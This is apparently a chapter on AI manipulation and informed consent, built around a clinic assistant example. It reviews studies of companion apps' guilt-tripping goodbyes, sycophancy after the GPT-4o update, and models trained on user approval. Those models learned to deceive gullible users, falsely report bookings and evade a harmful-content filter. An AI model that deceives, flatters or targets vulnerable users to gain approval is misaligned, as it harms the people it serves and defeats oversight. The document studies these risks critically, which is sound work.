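Version C could arise without anyone at the clinic planning it. An assistant rewarded for signatures could learn, from records of which messages worked, to write to patients on evenings when they are lonely. This may not count as manipulation under some of the accounts described earlier, which depend on a person intending to hide something or misdirect the patient's feelings. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, already put emotional pressure on users, and it is often unclear whether their makers intended this.

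### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps often try to keep users who say they are leaving. The Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model chat briefly with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps used emotional tactics in 37 percent of their replies to the goodbye on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used them.

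To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, picked at random. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

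| Tactic | From Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt and neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
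| Teasing hook | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3 percent of the manipulative replies, and the experiments did not include it.

The hook kept people in the conversation by making them curious. In a sample of the conversations that continued after it, every participant wanted to know what Jessie had to say. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and the study found no sign that guilt did either. Anger also led people to send more messages, though not to stay longer. One person answered the restraint with "Are you threatening me?" Across all five tactics, three-quarters of those who kept writing said again that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

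So part of the extra engagement was people trying to leave a second time. The hook is more worrying because it held people longest without making them any keener to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, even though they rated it as more manipulative. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on any bond with Jessie. A company that tracked both time spent and customers lost would have reason to keep it.

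De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the apps' tactics came from instructions developers wrote or from training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be clingy because that is their role.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how attachment develops by varying how strongly an AI displayed relationship-seeking behaviour. Gausen defines this as behaviour that encourages users to treat the AI as a social partner. It includes displaying emotion, claiming to have had life experiences, and showing personal interest in the user.

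They controlled it with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. If *a* is the list at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the model carries on from

*a* + *λv*

instead of from *a*. Kirk and colleagues found *v* by training on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike, so that adding *v* made the friendly reply likelier and subtracting it made the businesslike one likelier. The number *λ* sets the dose. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was intensely friendly. A written instruction could have had a similar effect, but users can talk a model out of an instruction, and in tests they could not easily talk it out of the vector.

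In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses and either emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the cold ones. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

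Meanwhile, people came to want the AI more. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their ratings were about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month in every group, faster at higher doses. Yet people felt less and less understood. Those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation.

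The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good, so it may partly reflect how people feel when something ends. But Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants choose at the end between finishing at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

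About 23 percent of participants liked the AI less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency, and estimate that relationship-seeking produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it. The estimate rose to one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. They sorted people by the direction their ratings moved, so even a slight change could count. The relationship-seeking versions briefly improved people's mood after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

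### Why moderate friendliness bound people most

Attachment peaked at a *λ* of 0.5, as did people's enjoyment and their interest in future AI companionship, and all three were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine gushes or claims to have had experiences, much as an almost human robot can seem creepy. They did not test this explanation, but they ruled out the simplest alternative, that a *λ* of 1 made the model incoherent.

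The peak matters because ordinary chatbots are close to it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a *λ* of about 0.3. A developer who wanted to avoid fostering attachment could not rely on users to complain, since the level of friendliness that makes them most attached is also the level they like best.

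### What attachment does not show about persuasion

Neither study shows that people who are attached to an AI are easier to persuade about anything else. De Freitas and colleagues measured whether people stayed and did not measure their beliefs. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss moral dilemmas and a donation to charity with the AI each week, but will report those results in a separate paper.

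Long exposure to a persuasive chatbot is not enough by itself to change people's views much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant that people used for two months covertly argued against their view on a policy. The researchers estimate that this would shift a vote on the policy by about 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly had about ten times the effect on people's opinions. However, the assistant in the two-month test was not designed to win affection. If the hip patient grew fond of the clinic's assistant, she might take its advice about surgery more readily, or she might just enjoy the chats and keep postponing the decision.

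### How training on approval can reward emotional influence

Developers often train chatbots on what people approve of in short conversations. That is when friendliness has its greatest appeal, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Approval can also reward worse things than friendliness, by the following route:

1. The chatbot answers many users, and its replies vary somewhat by chance.
2. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
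3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.
4. Some replies earned approval because they flattered the user or concealed a mistake. The button records only the approval, so training reinforces these replies as well.
5. The developer repeats the cycle with the new version, which starts out more flattering than the last.
6. If users' messages reveal who approves of what, the chatbot learns to treat different people differently.

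Suppose the clinic trains its assistant on patients' ratings. Out of every 100 patients, 98 mostly prefer an honest answer, and 2 are so lonely or anxious that they prefer a soothing one, even if it is misleading. With invented numbers:

| | Approve of an honest reply | Approve of a misleading, soothing reply |
|---|---|---|
| 98 ordinary patients | 70% | 30% |
| 2 susceptible patients | 40% | 90% |

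An assistant that is honest with everyone earns 69.4 approvals per 100 patients, and one that misleads everyone earns 31.2. An assistant that misleads only the 2 susceptible patients earns the most, 70.4. Training for approval therefore pushes the assistant towards targeting those patients. A manager who watched the average would see a one-point improvement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen in practice, at least with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it for approval over repeated rounds. In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. In another, the booking tool kept failing, and the model learned to tell users that their tickets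 were booked.

They then made only 2 percent of the users in the first setting susceptible. Short descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible, as long as something in the text set them apart.

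Two obvious remedies did poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about the tickets and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by bringing up the weather, which also avoided a thumbs-down and was harder to detect.

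These are old, small models, and the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

### The GPT-4o update

Half a year later, a version of the same problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

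OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change seemed beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment of the combined effect, so the episode does not prove that the new reward alone was responsible.

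OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reaction. If the fault was pleasing users too much, these results are unsurprising, because a model with that fault would do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to block releases over it even when user trials look good.

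### Warmth and false beliefs

A chatbot can also become sycophantic without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions of fact, medicine and conspiracy theories.

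The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France. It was about 12 points when the user said they were sad before asking a question, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

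In the clinic, the hip patient might write, "I'm very low tonight. At least it's only drinkers who get confused after an operation." A warm assistant would be more likely to agree with her. She might then sign while holding a false belief that nobody intended to give her.

Ibrahim and colleagues' main evidence that warmth itself caused the mistakes is that two of the models, when trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, did about as well as the original models or better. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature*.

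*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation. Any training on new conversations can make a model less accurate, so the paper argues for a further comparison with models trained on the same conversations in no particular tone. The cold models partly address this objection, because they were trained on the same conversations. But their replies were also short and direct, which might have improved their accuracy and hidden some damage from the training.

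Evidence from a different method supports Ibrahim and colleagues. When Kirk and colleagues moved their steering vector from its coldest to its friendliest extreme, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that telling a model to be warm made it less reliable, but not as consistently as training did.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in to users may also fail to change its answer when it should. For example, if the patient says her anaesthetist put her risk of delirium higher than the assistant did, the assistant ought to revise its answer.

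### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In none of these cases is there evidence that anyone told a model to manipulate people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what manipulation could mean when the designers did not intend it. They identify four features that definitions draw on:

- *Incentive*: the behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training. One can draw the causes as a chain, such as message → patient's mood → signature → reward. If a path from the system's action to its reward runs through the person's mood, the system has an incentive to influence that mood.
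- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness or a human-like mind.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- *Harm*: on one proposal, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

The features come apart in the cases above:

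| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needy goodbyes | Unknown, but likely if the company rewards longer chats | Unknown | Low, since the plea is plain to see | Lost time and irritation |
| Williams and colleagues' models | Yes, approval | Disputed | High | Serious, in simulation |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, in part | No evidence of planning | High for users who took the flattery as honest | Possible |
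| Warm models | None for agreeing with falsehoods | No evidence of planning | High | False beliefs, including medical ones |

The first row raises a problem for Carroll and colleagues, who agree with Susser and colleagues that manipulation probably has to be covert. Jessie's "I need you!" is an open guilt trip, yet participants rated it as manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act (2023)* treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case.

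### Does manipulation need intent?

One answer is that manipulation requires intent. Otherwise, an assistant that sent the consent form on a bad evening by chance would count as a manipulator. On Carroll and colleagues' definition, intent separates such accidents from a systematic pattern. They also discuss a more exact test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which, roughly, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better according to its own goals and model of the world.

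Nobody can yet reliably determine a language model's goals or how it represents the world. As the nearest substitute, Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning often expressed a willingness to deceive the susceptible users, nearly always for their supposed good. This looks like intent, but written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, and here training seemed to have pushed it towards justifying whatever earned approval. A definition that depends on such evidence would be hard to apply and would favour developers who never looked for it.

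A second answer is to judge influence by whether training systematically rewarded it, rather than by intent. Developers and auditors can examine the rewards directly. By itself, this standard would count too much as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that a program that teaches mathematics has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and would be useless without one. A system may also have an incentive it never acts on. The standard should therefore also require that the system actually behaves in the rewarded way, and that its behaviour depends on something like the person's loneliness or gullibility rather than on their reasons. It then comes close to Klenk's account of the persuader who is indifferent to reasons.

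Williams and colleagues' models meet this stricter standard because they gave the same user different advice depending on whether the description made her seem gullible. The warm models do not meet it, because nothing in their training rewarded them for agreeing with false beliefs. They seem to have learned to do so as a side effect of learning a warm tone. They are better described as unreliable than manipulative, although a patient they mislead is no better off than one who is manipulated.

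The third answer is that the developer is responsible whatever the system intended. Carroll and colleagues insist on this even for systems that behave unpredictably, and OpenAI accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". This addresses the worry that nobody is to blame if the machine has no intentions. It doesn't settle whether the system manipulated anyone, since a developer can also be responsible for mistakes.

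The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that a person can manipulate others without intending to, by pursuing an aim and being reckless about the means. Her view suggests when developers can fairly be blamed for an effect they didn't foresee. In 2022, a developer who trained a chatbot on approval might have pleaded ignorance. After the experiments of 2024 and the GPT-4o update, a developer who does so without checking how the chatbot treats vulnerable users is being reckless.

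The second and third answers work best together, one for recognising manipulation and the other for deciding who is responsible for it. Suppose the clinic rewards its assistant for signatures and never mentions loneliness. An audit finds that patients whose recent messages sound lonely get the consent form late in the evening, while those who sound cheerful get it at noon. That pattern is enough to call the assistant's behaviour manipulative, without a theory of its inner workings. The clinic is responsible for choosing the reward and not checking its effects, and the company that supplied the model may share the blame if it knew of the risk and gave no warning. If the manager reads the audit and leaves the assistant running because signatures are up, the clinic then intends the influence as well.

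## Disclosure and informed consent

If an audit shows that a clinic's AI system sends lonely patients the consent form late in the evening, the clinic might keep the system and add a notice saying so. Whether the notice would make a patient's consent informed depends partly on what people detect when an AI system steers them and on how being told changes what they do.

### How much people notice

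In a trial led by researchers at Tsinghua University, most people who talked with a manipulative AI agent called it helpful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants three imagined situations each, either about a purchase or about an emotional difficulty such as a conflict with a close friend (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

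The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one of the harmful options. A third agent had the same goal and a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts to a harmful option: purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
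| Shifts to a harmful option: emotional difficulties | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the agent helpful: purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the agent helpful: emotional difficulties | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence: purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence: emotional difficulties | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The abstract gives purchase rates of 35.8 percent for the neutral agent and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one, but the results section and detailed tables give 28.3 and 61.4 percent. Only the latter figures add up to 100 percent with the other outcomes.

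The list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts, but the experiment tested only what the tactics added. It doesn't show that emotional modelling is useless, because both manipulative agents had instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and emotions. All three agents also had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The third agent mostly chose pleasant tactics, and used guilt in about 5 percent of its replies on emotional difficulties and 2 percent on purchases.

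Nobody in the trial lost money or a friendship. The researchers never asked participants directly whether they thought the agent had an ulterior motive, so some may have suspected one without mentioning it.

People also missed much of the promotion when they were choosing something for themselves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 e-book readers in the United States pick a book they expected to receive. The researchers promoted one book in five, chosen at random. Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of named books that were actually promoted, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

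| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The label and warning together lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect, though a drop of 12 points would also fit the data. The chatbot argued in much the same way with or without the label, praising the promoted books and describing the others flatly or with caveats. Belittling the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. This may help explain why the label did so little, since a shopper can discount praise for a book marked "Sponsored" but may not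 think to discount lukewarm descriptions of the other books.

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it tailor its praise less to the reader and treat the other books more fairly. About 20 percent of people would have picked a promoted book by chance. Measured against that baseline, the instruction reduced the chatbot's influence by roughly half.

Covert influence was far weaker in the two-month political experiment mentioned earlier. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 users of an assistant they had built. For one group, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. The open conversation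 shifted a hypothetical vote on the policy by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert remarks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert group also saw less about basic income. Four in ten people in that group saw no remark about it. In the covert conversations that did include one, the sentences naming the policy came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A clinic's assistant would have more chances to raise its subject, because patients write to it about their operations. Version C doesn't need such a chance, since the assistant makes no argument.

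Users of the covert assistant rated it slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But people can notice persuasion without resisting it. Those who had the open conversation saw clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed many of their minds.

### Warnings and training

Warnings can weaken persuasion considerably, depending on what they tell people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 among those who saw the same label along with the bot's aim and its actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal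 that aim.

At least 98 percent of each group knew they had talked with an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The longer notice disclosed the bot's aim, method and concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered.

A general warning may be enough to weaken AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. In one of the two experiments, the model used either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across tactics and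 topics.

Warnings did worse against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the bot less than people who saw no banner. But they felt just as understood and cared for, were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more inclined to make amends. One explanation the researchers suggest, but did not test, is that a warning changes people's deliberate judgement of the AI, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood.

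If that is right, disclosure protects people better against arguments than against emotional comfort. A patient who learns that the clinic wants her signature might check the assistant's claims more carefully and still find its friendly messages hard to resist.

Training people could help them in conversations that carry no warning. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples show how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then dealt with an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no stated cause or recommended a hotel.

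The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37 percent of a trained group would be. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent, and participants knew that no real money would change hands. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training may also weaken beneficial persuasion. A trained patient might distrust an accurate account of the anaesthetic as much as a message timed for when she is tired.

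### What the patient needs to know

Informed consent requires adequate information, understanding, and freedom from controlling influence. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* points out that disclosure is not part of the term's meaning. Professionals have a duty to disclose so that consent can be informed, but a person may already know what they disclose or may not understand it. The "AI-generated" label met a duty to disclose without making people better informed.

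A clinic could tell the patient that the assistant is an AI, what it is trying to achieve, or what it has inferred about her feelings. EU law now requires the first disclosure. It is easy to make and matters to anyone who would otherwise mistake the assistant for a human, such as a confused patient or someone hearing a human-sounding voice on the phone. But most people who type to a chatbot already know it is an AI.

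Disclosing the assistant's goal is more important. The clinic could write, "We'd like you to have this operation, and we reward the assistant when patients sign." The patient could then allow for that interest, as she would with a salesman. A warning halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which suggests that people care about this information. But a warning can also make people reject good arguments, so the result doesn't show that half of the original effect was illegitimate.

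None of these experiments told people what the system had inferred about their feelings. For a patient, this would be the most revealing disclosure, because it would explain why she is getting a particular message now and let her correct the system's mistakes. It could also be unwelcome. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour, warns that users may feel uncomfortable at being "perceived" by an AI, particularly when the inference sounds critical. A patient who was shown a description of her mood before every reply would also soon stop reading the descriptions.

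The British public seems less worried about systems responding to feelings than about how people use the information. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports on focus groups with 46 people and a survey of 2,068 adults. One survey question described a toy that would interpret the emotion in a child's voice and adapt its play. Opinion was divided on whether this sounded like fun, with 38 percent comfortable and 34 percent not. But 68 percent had concerns about where the emotional data would go and who could use it, for example to sell the child more toys, and 63 percent had concerns about what the toy might tell the child. One focus group member said, "it just depends on what the data is used for". The survey didn't ask about clinics or chatbots, and people may be more protective of children than of themselves.

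A workable rule would be for the assistant to disclose any inference it uses in a way the patient would not expect. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, what people can reasonably expect also determines whether an influence counts as hidden. The assistant would have to tell the patient if it was using her mood to decide when to send the consent form, but not if it was wording a reply gently because she seemed upset.

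### Understanding under fear or loneliness

*“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART* explains that, in the influential theory of informed consent developed by the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. They distinguish this from the capacity to act autonomously, which a person may have without exercising it on a given occasion. A clinic can therefore consider a patient fully competent and still doubt that she acted autonomously when she signed a particular consent form.

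Fear can take up her attention and keep her from understanding. If she can think only about not waking up, she may read the paragraph on delirium without taking it in. The clinic can check by asking her to explain in her own words what might go wrong and how likely it is, and by asking again the next morning.

Loneliness is harder to detect by testing a patient's understanding. A lonely patient might describe every risk correctly and still sign the consent form because the assistant was kind to her and she didn't want to disappoint it. Any fault in her consent would come from the pressure on her to agree, not from a lack of understanding.

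The experiments are little help here because none tested people's understanding. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, for good ethical reasons, so the hip patient could not have taken part. They found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful shifts in their purchasing decisions. But the researchers tested more than two dozen personal characteristics and other factors, so one or two results like this could easily arise by chance.

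The clinic should not conclude that frightened or lonely people can't decide for themselves. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* cites the philosopher Mackenzie, who argues that respect for autonomy can counter the sense of powerlessness that often comes with vulnerability. The clinic can respect the patient's autonomy by offering her a second conversation on another day instead of deciding for her that she is too upset to choose.

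### When influence is controlling

*Paternalistic persuasion* describes Faden and Beauchamp's scale of influence. Coercion, an intentional threat that the person cannot resist, is at the controlling end. Persuasion, in which someone comes to believe something through reason and freely accepts it, is at the other end. Manipulation covers everything in between. Faden and Beauchamp call it a "catch-all category", according to *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare*.

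Manipulation, in the broad sense, covers very different kinds of influence. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* reports that it includes offering incentives and increasing a person's options as well as deceiving her and withholding information. A free taxi home after surgery and a lie about the death rate would both be manipulation. Calling something manipulation in this sense doesn't settle whether the patient's consent is valid, because that requires asking how hard the influence was for her to resist.

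Faden and Beauchamp also contrast reason with emotion, and Beauchamp and James Childress say that using a particular tone of voice can be a form of manipulation. By that standard, a nurse who lowers her voice to calm a frightened patient might be manipulating him. The scale of control is more useful without the contrast between reason and emotion.

How easily someone can resist an influence depends on the person as well as the method. Even when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot openly tried to persuade people, 39 percent chose a book it had not promoted. This average is a poor guide to how a particular shopper will respond, and a worse one for a woman deciding on surgery, since patients may differ greatly in how strongly a remark about a daughter affects them.

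A weak hidden influence can control a decision more than a strong open one, because people can deliberately resist only the pressure they notice. If a surgeon bluntly tells a patient that she ought to have the operation, she can argue or change the subject. A consent form that arrives when she is tired may put much less pressure on her, but if she doesn't notice that the timing is influencing her, she has no reason to push back.

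*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, concludes that informing people cannot produce consent if "the decision was not truly theirs to begin with". Taken strictly, this would invalidate almost every choice, since people are always subject to influences they don't notice. A more practical test is whether the patient makes the same decision without the influence. The clinic can check this by asking her again on a different day, after telling her how it chose the first one.

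Good intentions don't make an influence easier to resist. *Blurred lines*, a study of home care, describes staff who sweet-talk patients over time until they accept what the staff prefer. It places this near persuasion on the scale, partly because the staff act for the patient's well-being. Any clinic would give the same reason for a hip replacement. The motive may make the staff's conduct more forgivable, but a patient whom they gradually wear down has no more control than if they had done it for money.

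The standard is already stricter for sterilisation. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* argues that manipulating a woman into sterilisation clearly counts as coercive or otherwise involuntary care under human rights standards, even if she signs. A hip replacement lacks the history of abuse that makes sterilisation a special case, but it is also permanent, and that alone is a reason to be careful about how the clinic gets a signature.

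### Modelling, influence and the operation

The patient's signature on the surgical form covers the surgery. It doesn't permit the clinic to estimate her feelings or to use the estimates to change her mind. She would have to agree to each of these separately:

| What she agrees to | What she needs to know | How she could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling: the assistant estimates her feelings and the reasons for her resistance | What it infers and from what, how long the clinic keeps it, and who can see it | "Stop tracking my mood", after which the clinic deletes the estimates |
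| Influence: the assistant uses the estimates to change her mind | Whose goal it pursues and which methods it may use | "Just answer my questions" |
| The operation | The procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives | Cancelling, at any time before the anaesthetic |

She might accept the first agreement and reject the second, because she likes gentle replies but doesn't want anyone to try to influence her. Or she might reject both and still want the operation. If a clinic let patients book only through an assistant that monitors their moods, it would make surgery conditional on the other two agreements, so her acceptance of them would mean little.

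Modelling is the hardest of the three to consent to in advance, because nobody can list what a system will infer from messages the patient hasn't written yet. *Behavior Latticing* recommends explicit consent, user control over what the system collects, and transparency about how its insights shape its output. Transparency matters most here, because the patient can judge an inference once she sees how the assistant uses it. The estimate may also be wrong, and her consent to gentle treatment when she is afraid doesn't cover being told about a fear she doesn't have.

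### Consent given in advance

People sometimes ask an AI to pressure them. A smoker might tell a chatbot, "Push me to quit, and don't let me talk you out of it." Because he chose the goal, the objection that the chatbot is imposing someone else's doesn't apply. The charge of hidden influence is also weaker, because he knows to expect pressure even if he can't tell which messages are part of it.

But his request is vague. Pushing could mean a daily reminder, a picture of a diseased lung or a message about his children growing up without him. The request hardly counts as permission to lie, or to use what the chatbot learns about his marriage. For his consent to be informed, he would have to agree on the goal, the methods, an end date and what will happen when he wants the pushing to stop.

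Two weeks later, at eleven at night, he writes, "Leave me alone. I'm having a cigarette." Philosophers compare such cases to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. By that analogy, the chatbot should keep pushing, because this is the moment he was worried about. But he may have learned something in those two weeks, such as how miserable the pressure makes him, and a chatbot that ignored him could not tell whether he had changed his mind or only had a craving.

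A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to remind him once: "You asked me to push you at moments like this. Do you still want me to stop?" If he says yes, the chatbot stops, and it may ask the next day whether he wants to resume. This takes his earlier wish into account but leaves the decision with him. He could agree to stronger terms, such as an hour's delay before the chatbot stops, but he should always be able to end the arrangement.

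The shopping experiment is a rough test of how people feel afterwards about influence they accepted in general terms. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, participants could choose again, an option the hip patient doesn't have after surgery. In each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, but some changed their minds once they knew the details, even though they had agreed to deception in general.

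She might also ask to be pressured. In spring, months before the operation, she could write, "Don't let me put it off again." The approach-avoidance model predicts that her fear will be weakest then and rise sharply as the date approaches, so she would be consenting when she could least imagine wanting to withdraw her consent. Her calmer judgement isn't necessarily the better one, because in autumn she may be exaggerating the danger or may finally be taking the risk of delirium seriously.

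For surgery, the later refusal has to prevail, because doctors may not operate on a patient who refuses. Her request in spring could justify reminding her in autumn what she wrote and why, but not hiding the cancellation button, or making her feel guilty without her prior agreement.

### What consent would require in A, B and C

Version A comes close to meeting all the requirements. The assistant asks about the patient's fear, so she knows what it has learned and how. It gives her the facts, including one she didn't ask for, and leaves her time to think them over. The clinic should still tell her that it would like her to have the operation, and ask before storing her answer for later use. Knowing this might make her a little more sceptical, but nothing in version A depends on her not knowing it.

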